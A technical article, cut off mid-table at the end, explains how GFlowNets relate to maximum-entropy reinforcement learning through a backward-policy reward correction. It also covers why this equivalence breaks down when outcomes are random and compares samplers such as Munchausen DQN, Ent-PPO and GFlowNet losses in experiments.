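The paper that introduced GFlowNets gave the formula n(x)R(x) and proved that the bias disappears on trees. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues made the stronger claim that "An equivalence only exists if" the graph is a tree, apart from the final state where all routes end. They saw this as a strong motivation for using GFlowNets instead of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

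The formula was right, and the uncorrected policy is biased. But the "only" in the claim depended on the assumption that the reward must stay as it is, with none given for intermediate steps. Tiapkin and colleagues dropped that assumption and refuted the claim. Tristan Deleu and Yoshua Bengio, who both co-wrote the earlier paper, accepted the refutation in a 2024 paper with other colleagues. Deleu and colleagues write there that the connection had long seemed superficial in general, but that the two approaches are the same up to a correction of the reward.

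### Charging for the route

The correction uses a backward policy P_B, which can be any backward policy as long as it stays fixed. The reinforcement learning policy receives a reward of ln P_B(s|s') for each step from s to s', and a reward of ln R(x) when it finishes with x. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that when T = 1 and later rewards are not discounted, the optimal policy for this problem is the forward policy of the GFlowNet with the same rewards R(x) and backward policy P_B.

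A probability is at most 1, so ln P_B is zero or negative and acts as a penalty for entering a state that has several predecessors. In the example with the uniform backward policy, the step into x4 has a penalty of ln 2 = 0.693 from either s1 or s2, and all other steps have none. From s1, going to x3 has value 0 and going to x4 has value −0.693, so V(s1) = ln(1 + 1/2) = ln 1.5. The same holds for s2, and V(s0) = ln(1.5 + 1.5) = ln 3. At s0 the policy still picks s1 or s2 with probability 1/2 each, but from s1 it now picks x3 with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3 and x4 with probability 1/3. So x3 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The two routes to x4 have probability 1/6 each and together give 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for x5.

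The proof works backwards from the finished objects and shows that the value of every state is the logarithm of its flow. At a finished object, V(x) = ln R(x), and R(x) is the flow there. Now take an earlier state s and suppose that V(s') = ln F(s') for all the states that can come next. Then

Q(s,s') = ln P_B(s|s') + ln F(s') = ln F(s→s'),

by the definition of P_B. The log-sum-exp turns these back into flows, adds them up and takes the logarithm, so V(s) = ln Σ F(s→s') = ln F(s). The policy is exp(Q(s,s') − V(s)), which equals F(s→s')/F(s), the forward policy. In the example, the values ln 1.5 and ln 3 are the logarithms of the flows through s1 and s0.

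So when a GFlowNet adds up the flows leaving a state, it does the same calculation as a soft Bellman equation. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that this also explains the logarithms in the GFlowNet training losses, which earlier papers had justified only on numerical grounds.

If we change the temperature T but keep the same rewards, the policy samples routes in proportion to the product of R(x) and P_B, both raised to the power 1/T. Raising R(x) to that power is the usual effect of temperature, but raising P_B to it is a mistake, because the backward probabilities of the routes to an object then no longer add up to one. At T = 1/2, each route to x4 in the example gets a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2. The total weight of x4 falls to 1/2 while x3 and x5 keep a weight of 1, so the probabilities of x3, x4 and x5 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A low temperature therefore overcorrects and makes x4 too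 rare. Multiplying the charge by T, so that each step earns T ln P_B, fixes this.

Tiapkin and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning methods compared with GFlowNets in the original GFlowNet experiments had no rewards for intermediate steps and used a temperature that was either below 1 or adjusted automatically during training. Their target distribution was therefore biased, so they could not have matched the GFlowNet's distribution however well they were trained.

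Deleu and colleagues generalize the theorem. They show that only the total reward along each route matters, and that it has to equal

r(x) + T · (sum of ln P_B along the route).

The policy then samples each route in proportion to exp(r(x)/T) times the route's backward probability. Summing over all routes to x gives exp(r(x)/T), which is R(x) to the power 1/T. The correction therefore divides an object's weight among its routes, whereas the uncorrected objective gives each route the full weight.

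The total reward can be split across the steps in any way, which is useful when partial objects have meaningful scores. One example is learning the structure of a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. A system can build the diagram one arrow at a time, and every partial diagram is a valid candidate. The system can therefore receive the change in the log-posterior after each arrow, plus the term T ln P_B, and nothing at the end. The optimal policy samples the same distribution over diagrams as it would if the whole score came at the end. The backward probabilities may also depend on more of the route than the current state.

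### What a small loss of value guarantees

In the single-choice problem, every policy falls short of the maximum score by T times its KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy. The corrected step-by-step problem has the same property, with routes in place of options. At T = 1, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that a policy π has a value at the start of

V^π(s0) = ln Z − KL(routes under π ‖ target routes),

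where the target probability of a route to x is R(x)/Z times the route's backward probability. The shortfall in value is therefore a KL divergence between two distributions over routes.

Ignoring part of the outcome can't increase the divergence between two distributions, so the divergence over finished objects, which is what we care about, is at most the divergence over routes. If a policy's value is within 0.01 nats of the maximum, its distribution over objects is within 0.01 nats of exact proportional sampling.

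The converse fails, as shown by scoring three policies for the example on the corrected objective with the uniform backward policy. The maximum is ln 3 = 1.099.

| Policy | Probability of x3, x4, x5 | Share of x4 built through s1 | Corrected value | KL divergence over routes | KL divergence over objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum of the corrected objective | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 |
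| Optimum of the uncorrected objective | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.040 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Exact sampler that builds x4 only through s1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.868 | 0.231 | 0 |

The policy in the last row produces every molecule with exactly the right probability, but it scores lower than the biased policy that produces x4 half the time, because its route probabilities, given the molecule, differ from the backward policy's. In general, the divergence over routes equals the divergence over objects plus the average, over objects, of the divergence between the two policies' distributions over routes to each object.

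With a fixed backward policy, then, the objective requires a particular mixture of construction orders as well as sampling in proportion to reward. The user probably doesn't care about the orders. At the exact optimum the extra requirement does no harm, since a policy can meet both at once. But when a network can't represent the optimum, or hasn't reached it yet, fitting the orders can interfere with proportional sampling, so a better score doesn't always mean better samples.

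### A dictionary between the two fields

The optimal policies coincide, and several of the training methods are also the same under different names. In the table, the reinforcement learning side uses the corrected reward, and the flow arriving at x is R(x) to the power 1/T.

| GFlowNets | Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forward policy, P_F | Optimal policy, π |
| T ln F(s) | Value of a state, V(s) |
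| T ln F(s→s') | Value of a step, Q(s,s') |
| T ln Z | Value at the start, V(s0) |
| T ln P_B(s given s') | Reward for the step from s to s' |
| Subtrajectory balance loss | Path consistency learning loss, divided by T² |
| Detailed balance loss | Soft Q-learning loss, divided by T² |
| Trajectory balance on the policy's own routes | Policy gradient with ln Z as a baseline |

Subtrajectory balance is trajectory balance for any stretch of a route, say from state a to state b. It measures the mismatch

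ln F(b) − ln F(a) + Σ (ln P_B − ln P_F),

where the sum runs over the steps in between, and training reduces the square of this number. Path consistency learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, several years older than the GFlowNet losses. It measures the mismatch

V(b) − V(a) + Σ (r − T ln π).

If we replace V with T ln F, r with T ln P_B and π with P_F, every term becomes T times the corresponding term in the GFlowNet version. So the squared losses differ by a factor of T², as Deleu and colleagues prove. This constant factor changes the size of the training steps but not the solution, and at T = 1 the losses are identical.

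When the stretch is a single step, subtrajectory balance reduces to detailed balance. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is soft Q-learning, in which a network learns Q(s,s') by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. One network is enough because both the policy and the value can be computed from Q. GFlowNet implementations have usually trained separate networks for the policy and the flow. Tiapkin and colleagues match this setup to a dueling architecture, in which one output predicts how good a state is and another predicts how much better or worse each step is than the rest. The methods can still differ in practice, such as in whether they reuse old data and whether they compute targets from a delayed copy of the network.

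Deleu and colleagues also show an equivalence for problems in which every partial object counts as a finished one. In these problems, rewriting the soft Q-learning loss in terms of the policy alone gives a GFlowNet loss that Deleu and others had derived separately in 2022.

Trajectory balance is path consistency learning on complete routes, but it also has a relation to policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected value. This result depends on where the training routes come from. Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, prove that if the current policy generates the routes, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss is twice the gradient of the KL divergence over routes. The calculation is short. The loss is the square of the mismatch

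ln Z + ln P_F(route) − ln R(x) − ln P_B(route),

so its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is twice the mismatch times the gradient of ln P_F(route). Averaged over the policy's own routes, the gradient of ln P_F(route) is zero, because the probabilities of all routes always add up to one. Any constant in the mismatch therefore has no effect on the average, and what remains is twice the gradient of the divergence. Tiapkin and colleagues combine this with their formula for the value. Since the value is ln Z minus the divergence, reducing the trajectory balance loss on the policy's own routes raises the value by policy gradient.

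The estimate of ln Z drops out of the average gradient, but it still makes the gradient less noisy. Reinforcement learning researchers often get the same effect by subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from each result. Malkin and colleagues show that a GFlowNet updates its estimate of ln Z with the same calculation used to update a common baseline, the running average of past results.

If the routes come from another source, such as stored data or a more exploratory policy, trajectory balance no longer follows the policy gradient. Its loss is still zero at the right policy, so it can learn from these routes without reweighting them. Malkin and colleagues present this as the main advantage of GFlowNets over standard variational methods, which have to reweight the routes, making the gradient noisy. Path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning method, can also use routes from any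 source, so this advantage doesn't separate GFlowNets from reinforcement learning.

Soft actor-critic, one of the best-known maximum-entropy algorithms, has no GFlowNet counterpart, according to Deleu and colleagues. But an algorithm without a counterpart can still solve the corrected problem, and if it does, it learns the same policy. A network that reaches the optimum is both an optimal reinforcement learning policy for the corrected reward and a proportional sampler, whether it was trained with a GFlowNet loss or with soft Q-learning.

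### Choosing the backward policy

Every fixed backward policy leads to the same distribution over finished objects, so the designer can choose one for other reasons. Deleu and colleagues describe a choice that Sobhan Mohammadpour and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let n(s) be the number of routes from the start to s, and set

P_B(s|s') = n(s)/n(s').

These fractions cancel along a route, so every route to x has a backward probability of 1/n(x). This choice gives the routes the most entropy possible while keeping the objects in the right proportions, because the entropy over the routes to each object is highest when those routes are equally likely.

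The route-counting backward policy can differ from the uniform one. Suppose an object has two predecessors, one reached by three routes and the other by one. The uniform policy gives each predecessor a probability of 1/2, so the single route gets 1/2 and the other three get 1/6 each. The route-counting policy gives the predecessors 3/4 and 1/4, so each of the four routes gets 1/4.

The choice also makes the correction easier to understand. The reward corrections along any route to x add up to −T ln n(x), and by the theorem of Deleu and colleagues the policy can receive the total at the end. At T = 1, the finished object then gets a reward of ln(R(x)/n(x)), which cancels the policy's tendency to multiply R(x) by n(x). For sets built in any order, n(x) is the factorial of the set's size, and one could apply this fix without learning anything about flows.

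Most graphs have no such formula, so the system has to learn the counts. The number of routes n(s') to a state s' is the sum of n(s) over its predecessors s, so ln n(s') is the log-sum-exp of ln n(s) over those predecessors. This is a soft Bellman equation with no rewards, running from later states to earlier ones. Mohammadpour and colleagues therefore learn the counts by solving a second maximum-entropy problem on the reversed graph.

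### Where the theorems stop

The theorems assume that the backward policy stays fixed. Many GFlowNets learn it together with the forward policy, which can speed up training. In the example, learning u = 1 would make the exact sampler in the last row of the earlier table optimal, and the penalty for its choice of routes would disappear. But the backward policy supplies the step rewards, so learning it changes the reinforcement learning problem while the forward policy is being trained on it. Tiapkin and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that it might be analyzed as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other looks for the best policy, but they leave the derivation to later work.

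The theorems also cover only finite, discrete graphs, so they apply to choosing a molecule's fragments but not the angles between its bonds, which vary continuously. Tiapkin and colleagues propose extending the result beyond discrete spaces but don't prove the extension. Deleu and colleagues also give no proof, but they think the correction may carry over because a theory of GFlowNets for continuous spaces already exists.

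Finally, each step has to lead to a known state. Deleu and colleagues consider this a mild restriction for sampling problems, because whoever sets up the problem usually designs the steps. For example, adding a fragment to a molecule in a computer always gives the same result. An agent that acts in the world can't be sure what state its action will lead to.

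## Does the equivalence hold when outcomes are random?

When outcomes are random, the equivalence holds for the choice of each action but not for whole histories. The theorems in the previous section assume that every step leads to a known state. Without that assumption, sampling "in proportion to reward" can mean two things, and they can favour opposite actions.

A history is a complete sequence of actions and outcomes, and its return is the sum of its log-rewards. On the first reading, the system samples each history in proportion to exp(return/T) times the probability of its random outcomes. The second reading is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which averages the return over the random outcomes before taking the exponential. When outcomes are not random, there is nothing to average, so the two readings agree.

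Suppose T = 1 and there are two actions. Action A always returns 2. Action B returns 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns 0. History weighting gives A a weight of e² ≈ 7.4. The winning history of B gets 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220 and the losing one gets 0.99. B therefore has about 221 of the total weight of 229, and the system picks it 97% of the time. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses B's expected return of 0.1. Its weights are e² for A and e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 for B, so it picks B 13% of the time.

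A policy that maximizes expected return always takes A and gets 2. The maximum-entropy policy averages 1.75. The history-weighted policy averages 0.16, much worse than the 1.05 average from choosing between the two actions by coin toss.

Lowering the temperature makes the disagreement worse:

| Temperature | Probability of B, history weighting | Probability of B, maximum-entropy RL |
|---|---|---|
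| 10 | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 27.9% |
| 1 | 96.8% | 13.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.999% | 2.2% |

As T approaches zero, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning approaches the policy that maximizes expected return, while history weighting approaches a rule that picks the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely.

### Conditioning on success

The most direct way of treating control as Bayesian inference leads to history weighting. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) gives each time step an optimality variable like the one Korbak and colleagues use for a whole text. He then infers which actions were probably taken, given that all these variables are true. The resulting posterior weights each history by its probability under the world's dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its return.

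The example can be read this way after subtracting 10 from both actions' returns, so that exp(return) can serve as the probability of success. Action A then leads to "success" with probability e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, and B with probability 1.0%. B is about 30 times as likely to produce a success, so given a success, the action was B with probability 97%. This inference is correct, but it is not a reason to choose B, just as the fact that most overnight millionaires may have bought a lottery ticket is not a reason to buy one.

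In a problem with many steps, the same thing happens at every step. Working backwards from the end, Levine's posterior gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln E[exp(V(s'))],

where the expectation runs over the possible next states s'. The ordinary soft Bellman equation has E[V(s')] in that place. Levine calls the first version optimistic, because a single very good outcome can dominate the average of exponentials even when other outcomes are likely and terrible. He warns that it produces risk-seeking behaviour.

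Economists know this quantity as the certainty equivalent of exponential utility. An agent that maximizes the expected value of exp(return/T) is indifferent between a gamble and a sure return of

T ln E[exp(return/T)].

At T = 1, B's certainty equivalent is 5.40, so the agent would prefer B, with its average return of 0.1, to a guaranteed return of 5. If an action's return is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, its certainty equivalent is m + σ²/(2T). Variance therefore raises the certainty equivalent, and the effect is larger at lower temperatures.

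The proof for a single choice also explains the optimism. Let the "options" be the world's random outcomes and let the base distribution be their true probabilities, p. The theorem then gives T ln E[exp(return/T)] as the maximum, over all distributions q, of the expected return under q minus T · KL(q‖p). History weighting therefore scores an action as if the agent could change the odds, subject to a KL penalty. In the example, the best q raises B's chance of winning from 1% to 99.6%. The expected return is then 9.96, and subtracting the penalty of 4.56 nats leaves 5.40. Levine likewise explains that the agent is allowed to control the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. In reality the agent controls only its actions, so B's chance of winning stays at 1%.

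### Holding the world's probabilities fixed

Levine's correction is to forbid this control. He looks for the distribution over histories that is closest to the posterior, but considers only distributions that a policy could produce in the real world. The initial state and the dynamics keep their true probabilities, and only the policy can vary. When he writes out the KL divergence from such a distribution to the posterior, the dynamics appear in both and cancel. What remains to maximize is the maximum-entropy objective. Solving it backwards gives

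Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')],

with the plain expectation restored. This is variational inference, with the objective as the evidence lower bound.

Unlike in the deterministic problem, no policy can match the target exactly here, so the bound is not tight. The target gives B's winning history a probability of 96%, but no policy can produce it more than 1% of the time. With equal weight on the two actions, the logarithm of the total history weight is 5.43, and the best policy scores 2.14. The gap of 3.29 nats is the KL divergence between this policy's distribution over histories and the target.

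The two readings minimize opposite KL divergences to the same target. The maximum-entropy policy minimizes KL(real histories‖target), at 3.29 nats compared with 5.13 for the history-weighted policy. The history-weighted policy minimizes KL(target‖real histories), at 4.41 nats compared with 6.24 for the maximum-entropy policy. Imitation learning reduces the second divergence. If a developer collects histories, weights them by exp(return), and trains a policy to copy their actions, the result in this example is the history-weighted policy, which gambles 97% of the time.

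*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a further shortcoming in Levine's framing that fixing the dynamics doesn't resolve. The paper starts from the point that reinforcement learning means controlling an unknown system. The agent may need to try an action to learn the odds of its outcomes, and a rule that averages over fixed odds doesn't account for the value of what the agent would learn.

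### GFlowNets with noisy rewards

GFlowNet researchers have studied two kinds of randomness, in the measured reward and in the steps. A noisy reward is the easier case. In *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) prove that if R(x) is random, a well-trained standard GFlowNet samples x in proportion to exp(E[log R(x)]). This is because the usual losses square an error on the logarithmic scale, and the mean minimizes the average squared error.

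If R = exp(return), this gives exp(E[return]), so the standard method agrees with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and picks B 13% of the time. In a laboratory, R itself may be the quantity of interest, and the rule can then favor a steady result over a variable one with a higher mean. Suppose one molecule's assay reads 10 half the time and 0.1 half the time, and another's always reads 2. The first has a mean reading of 5.05 but a geometric mean of 1, so the sampler picks the second twice as often.

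To represent the noise instead of averaging it away, Zhang and colleagues' method learns the whole distribution of the flow along each step through its quantiles. By default, it picks steps in proportion to their mean flow, which is risk-neutral in R and therefore risk-seeking in ln R. In the example with R = exp(return), the mean flows are 7.4 and 221, so the probability of choosing B is again 97%.

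The user can also choose a different summary of the distribution. For example, using only the lowest 10% of outcomes excludes B's jackpot and lowers B's share to 12%. In slides on the work, Zhang reports that risk-averse versions entered the dangerous regions of a test grid less often.

### GFlowNets with random steps

Random steps are harder because the world, not the policy, decides part of what gets built. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks*, give a small example where two outcomes should come up 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, and standard training produces 5/12 and 7/12. Their remedy builds on an idea from Bengio and colleagues, who split each step in two. First the policy picks an action a, which leads to an intermediate state (s,a). Then the environment picks the next state s' from there. The flow condition becomes

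F(s) · π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a) = F(s') · P_B((s,a)|s'),

where P is the environment's transition probability. Pan and colleagues learn P from experience with a separate network.

They tested this on standard GFlowNet tasks with added noise, in which the environment sometimes replaces the chosen action with a random one. On grids, the new method came closest to the target distribution, while standard GFlowNets missed some high-reward regions on larger grids. When generating antimicrobial peptides with a 10% chance of a random action, the new method found 19.5 distinct high-reward groups on average over three runs, compared with 3.0 for a standard GFlowNet and 4.3 for soft actor-critic. This kind of noise is a fairly gentle test, though, because none of these tasks is built around a choice between a safe action and one with a small chance of a large reward.

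If a policy satisfies the new condition everywhere, finished objects appear in proportion to their rewards. But Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* that sometimes no policy can satisfy it. This happens in our example. With R = exp(return), B's winning outcome would have to appear 22,026 times as often as its losing one, but the world fixes that ratio at 1 to 99.

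The loss then can't reach zero, and the best fit depends on which histories the system trains on. For a single choice, the fitted logarithm of B's flow is the average of ln R − ln P over the outcomes in the training data. If wins make up 1% of B's data, as in reality, the trained policy picks B about 14% of the time. If the developer stores past runs and replays the good ones more often, until wins make up half of B's data, it picks B 99.5% of the time. Selective replay therefore changes which policy minimizes the loss, whereas in the deterministic theory it is harmless because every condition can hold at once.

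Jiralerspong and colleagues replace the condition at the environment's states with a weaker one. In their expected flow networks, or EFlowNets, the flow into a random event equals the expected flow out of it:

F(s) = E[F(s')].

Exactly one policy provably meets the EFlowNet conditions, whatever data it trains on. It picks each action in proportion to the expected total reward available afterwards. However, it is no longer guaranteed to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and how much it favors risky actions depends on what the designer defines as the reward. If R = exp(return), the expected rewards for A and B are 7.4 and 221, and the EFlowNet picks B 97% of the time, exactly as history weighting does. If R is the return itself (with a tiny positive number in place of 0), they are 2 and 0.1, and it picks B about 5% of the time.

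The same paper applies EFlowNets to games by treating the opponent as part of the environment, and reports that the resulting players beat AlphaZero in Connect-4 tournaments. A player gets a reward of e^λ for a win, 1 for a draw and e^−λ for a loss. Suppose it can either take a certain draw or set a trap that wins if the opponent blunders, which happens 10% of the time, and loses otherwise. Ignoring the paper's adjustment for the number of available moves, the player favours the trap whenever λ exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. Training by self-play reduces this problem, because the trap stops working once the opponent learns to avoid it.

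The uniqueness proof covers only trees. Any graph becomes a tree if each state includes its full history, but adding the history brings back the bias towards objects that can be reached by many routes. Deleu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no apparent consensus" on how to guarantee a proportional sampler when steps are random and objects can be reached by several routes.

Newer work hasn't solved this problem. *A Theory of Multi-Agent Generative Flow Networks* (2025) allows random transitions in its definitions, and its losses are smallest when the flow into each state equals the flow out. No policy can achieve that in the two-action example, for the reason Jiralerspong and colleagues gave. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) restates the equivalence with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning for the deterministic case.

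### Gambles that a maximizer would refuse

When outcomes are random, an exact sampler over histories can be more reckless than a maximizer, even if its reward is exactly right.

The problem is most serious when the bad outcome is a disaster. Change B so that it still returns 10 with probability 0.01 but otherwise returns −1,000. Its expected return is now about −990, and both a maximizer and a maximum-entropy policy would practically never choose it. History weighting still chooses it 97% of the time. The losing history's weight drops from 0.99 to almost zero, so the total for B falls only from 221 to 220. A history can't have a negative weight, so no loss, however large, can offset the weight of an unlikely win.

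The two readings agree when all the randomness comes from the policy, as when a language model writes a text on its own and samples every word. They can differ when an agent sends a request to a website or runs an experiment, because the agent doesn't control the result. *SkillFlow* (2026), which applies flow training to agents built on language models, relies on the standard GFlowNet theorem. That theorem assumes that the forward policy alone determines the probability of each next state, so it doesn't cover an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

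Both readings can also occur within one system. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, train a policy for simulated robots with a KL penalty, and their value function averages over next states as Levine's correction requires. The planner that guides this policy instead simulates many action sequences, weights the best ones by exp(−cost/T), and moves its plan towards those with the most weight. A heavy weight reflects a good plan if the simulator is deterministic, but if it is random, some of the weight goes to plans that were merely lucky, and the penalty then pulls the policy towards them. A developer could prevent this by running each plan several times and averaging its cost before taking the exponential.

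## What happens when proportional samplers are trained in practice?

On small problems, where researchers can compute the target distribution exactly, reinforcement learning with the corrected reward samples about as accurately as GFlowNets. On harder problems, both kinds of sampler sometimes miss most of the target distribution. A sampler can also end up producing one kind of object because its training objective favours that kind, in which case better training narrows its output further.

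### Reinforcement learning with the corrected reward

Tiapkin and colleagues tested their theorem with Munchausen DQN, a variant of soft Q-learning. It adds a multiple of the log-probability of the chosen step to each value the network learns to predict. This keeps the policy from changing too quickly, but it multiplies the entropy bonus by 1 − α, where α is a setting of the algorithm. The equivalence needs an effective temperature of 1, so they set the nominal temperature to 1/(1 − α). They compared the result with three GFlowNet losses: trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance.

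The simplest test for proportional samplers is a grid. The sampler starts in one corner, and each step either raises one coordinate by 1 or stops. Rewards are high near the corners and very low in between. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* uses a version with four dimensions and 20 positions per side, where the cells (2,2,2,2) and (17,17,17,17) share the highest reward. The first can be reached by 2,520 routes and the second by about 1.5 × 10^38, so without the backward-policy correction, a maximum-entropy policy would pick the second about 6 × 10^34 times as often.

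With the correction and a uniform backward policy, Munchausen DQN approached the target faster than all three GFlowNet losses on two- and four-dimensional grids. The GFlowNets improved when they learned their backward policies, and subtrajectory balance then beat Munchausen DQN in some cases. The other two losses were still slower than Munchausen DQN.

The second task is the molecule problem with about 10^16 states. The reward is a predicted binding score for a protein called sEH, raised to the power 4, 8, 10 or 16. A higher exponent acts like a lower temperature. A molecule with a score of 8 should appear 1.7 times as often as one with a score of 7 at exponent 4, and 8.5 times as often at exponent 16. Nobody can compute the whole target distribution, so Tiapkin and colleagues measured the correlation between the log-probabilities and log-rewards of test molecules. Munchausen DQN had a higher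 correlation than trajectory balance and detailed balance, and about the same as subtrajectory balance, though slightly lower at exponent 4. At exponent 10 it also found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any of the other methods. That count is weaker evidence of proportional sampling, because a sampler can find many good molecules without producing them in the right proportions.

The third task is to write strings of 120 bits. The experimenters chose 60 strings as peaks, and the reward falls by a factor of e for each bit that differs from the nearest peak. The sampler fills in blocks of 2 to 10 bits in any order. Munchausen DQN matched or beat the GFlowNet losses on correlation with the reward, except with 6-bit blocks, where subtrajectory balance did better. However, the sampler can reach every string by the same number of routes, so there is no bias to correct and this task tests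 only the learning algorithm.

### Do equivalent losses learn alike?

Deleu and colleagues compared the losses that their theorems pair up: path consistency learning with trajectory balance, and soft Q-learning with detailed balance. They also included soft actor-critic.

In one task, the sampler assigns one of five values to each of six variables, giving 15,625 complete assignments. Over 20 runs on each of four versions of the problem, trajectory balance and path consistency learning performed similarly and generally came closest to the target. Detailed balance and soft Q-learning also performed similarly to each other, and soft actor-critic did not improve on them significantly. In another task, the methods learned a posterior over the structures of five-variable Bayesian networks. The methods within each pair again performed similarly, while soft actor-critic did significantly worse on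 average, mainly because its training was unstable. Deleu and colleagues tuned its settings only lightly, so this result may understate how well it can perform.

The largest task was sampling evolutionary trees that need few mutations, using six biological datasets. The table gives the correlation between a tree's log-probability under the trained sampler and its log-reward, measured on 1,000 random trees.

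| Dataset | Trajectory balance | Path consistency | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.914 | 0.870 | 0.600 |
| DS2 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.702 |
| DS3 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.865 | 0.847 | 0.633 |
| DS4 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.932 |
| DS5 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.963 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| DS6 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.802 |

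The correlations for paired losses never differ by more than 0.045. Soft actor-critic has the lowest correlation on four datasets but the highest on DS4. On DS3, detailed balance reaches 0.865 but trajectory balance only 0.583. All five methods have the same optimal distribution over trees, so this gap comes entirely from training.

A high correlation between log-probability and log-reward doesn't guarantee accurate sampling. A policy that sampled trees in proportion to the square root of their rewards would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though it favoured good trees too weakly. The slope of the line relating the two quantities would show the error, and Deleu and colleagues also plot that slope.

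### Why the 2021 PPO baseline collapsed

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was one of the reinforcement learning baselines that settled on very few molecules in the original GFlowNet paper. PPO collects a batch of routes with the current policy and estimates each step's advantage, which is how much better the step turned out than the policy's average. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of steps with positive advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability too much before the next batch.

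According to *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, the 2021 baseline lacked both the backward-policy rewards and the entropy term, so a perfectly trained version would have produced only the object with the highest reward. Tiapkin and colleagues instead describe the baseline as having an entropy weight below 1, which would also have given it the wrong target. On either account, its failure is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning can sample in proportion to reward.

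Restoring only one of the missing terms doesn't produce proportional sampling. In the small graph from earlier, where two routes lead to x4, the sampler picks x4 too often with entropy alone. With backward-policy rewards but no entropy, each route to x4 earns 0.693 less total reward than the routes to x3 and x5, so the optimal policy never picks x4.

PPO needs one further change because it reuses each batch, and the paper calls the changed version Ent-PPO. When the objective includes entropy, each estimated advantage includes −ln π_old, where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. This term becomes out of date as the new policy π moves away from π_old, and subtracting KL(π‖π_old) from the objective with a weight of exactly 1 corrects for it.

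The example with rewards 1, 2 and 7 shows why. Suppose π_old picks each option a third of the time. The third option has the largest advantage, so maximizing the average advantage alone means always picking it. If we subtract the KL divergence, the proof for a single choice applies with π_old as the base distribution, so the best new policy is proportional to π_old times the exponential of the advantage. The two copies of π_old cancel, leaving probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. In a single-choice problem, one exact update therefore reaches the proportional sampler from any starting policy that gives every option some probability.

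With several steps, such a large jump is unsafe because the advantages are valid only if later choices still follow the old policy. Clipping limits the jump. In the grid experiments, removing the KL term made little difference with 4 passes per batch, but with 16 or 32 the sampler plateaued farther from the target. Removing clipping was harmless with 4 passes, made training unstable with 8, and caused it to fail with 16 or 32.

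### Results with both terms restored

The paper then compared Ent-PPO with GFlowNet losses on three problems small enough to check exactly: the grid with 160,000 cells, 65,536 short DNA sequences, and 161,051 small molecules. It measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the sampler's probabilities and the target's. The distance is 0 for an exact sampler and 1 for one that produces only objects with zero target probability. Ent-PPO matched or beat every alternative, even with one pass per batch, which makes it an ordinary policy gradient method. With extra passes, it needed fewer reward evaluations to learn. VarGrad, a version of trajectory balance that estimates ln Z from each batch, was competitive on the DNA sequences and molecules but failed on the grid.

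Much of this success depended on reducing noise. The simplest policy gradient, which multiplies every step's contribution by the return of the whole route, learned slowly and ended much further from the target. Learning a value for each state and subtracting it from the return helped greatly. *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes learning this value by balancing flows along parts of a route. This method did slightly worse than a standard reinforcement learning estimate in the comparison, but its value network was trained with only one pass per batch, while the standard estimate got four.

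The size of the advantage also depends on the benchmark. TRPO, an older relative of PPO, did much better when the minimum reward on the grid was 0.01 instead of the standard 0.001. The blocks around the 16 corners hold about 79% of the target's probability with the higher minimum and 97% with the lower one. The regions between the blocks are therefore emptier in the standard version, and TRPO often failed to cross them within the training budget.

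### A sampler can miss half the target at little cost

On larger problems, nobody can calculate the total variation distance, so the PPO paper estimates a lower and an upper bound on ln Z instead. The lower bound is the evidence lower bound from earlier, which is an average over routes that the sampler produces, and it is below ln Z by KL(sampler‖target). The upper bound averages the same quantity over routes drawn from the target, and it is above ln Z by KL(target‖sampler). The two bounds are equal if the sampler is exact.

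The Ising model shows why both are needed. It is a model of magnetism, here with a 16 × 16 grid of spins that each point up or down. The reward is higher when more neighbours agree. Flipping every spin leaves the reward unchanged, so an accurate sampler should produce mostly-up and mostly-down configurations equally often. The table gives results at the colder of the two temperatures tested. The last column measures how far the average spin is from its true value of zero.

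| Training method | Lower bound on ln Z | Upper bound on ln Z | Error in average spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | 309.53 | 525.82 | 0.980 |
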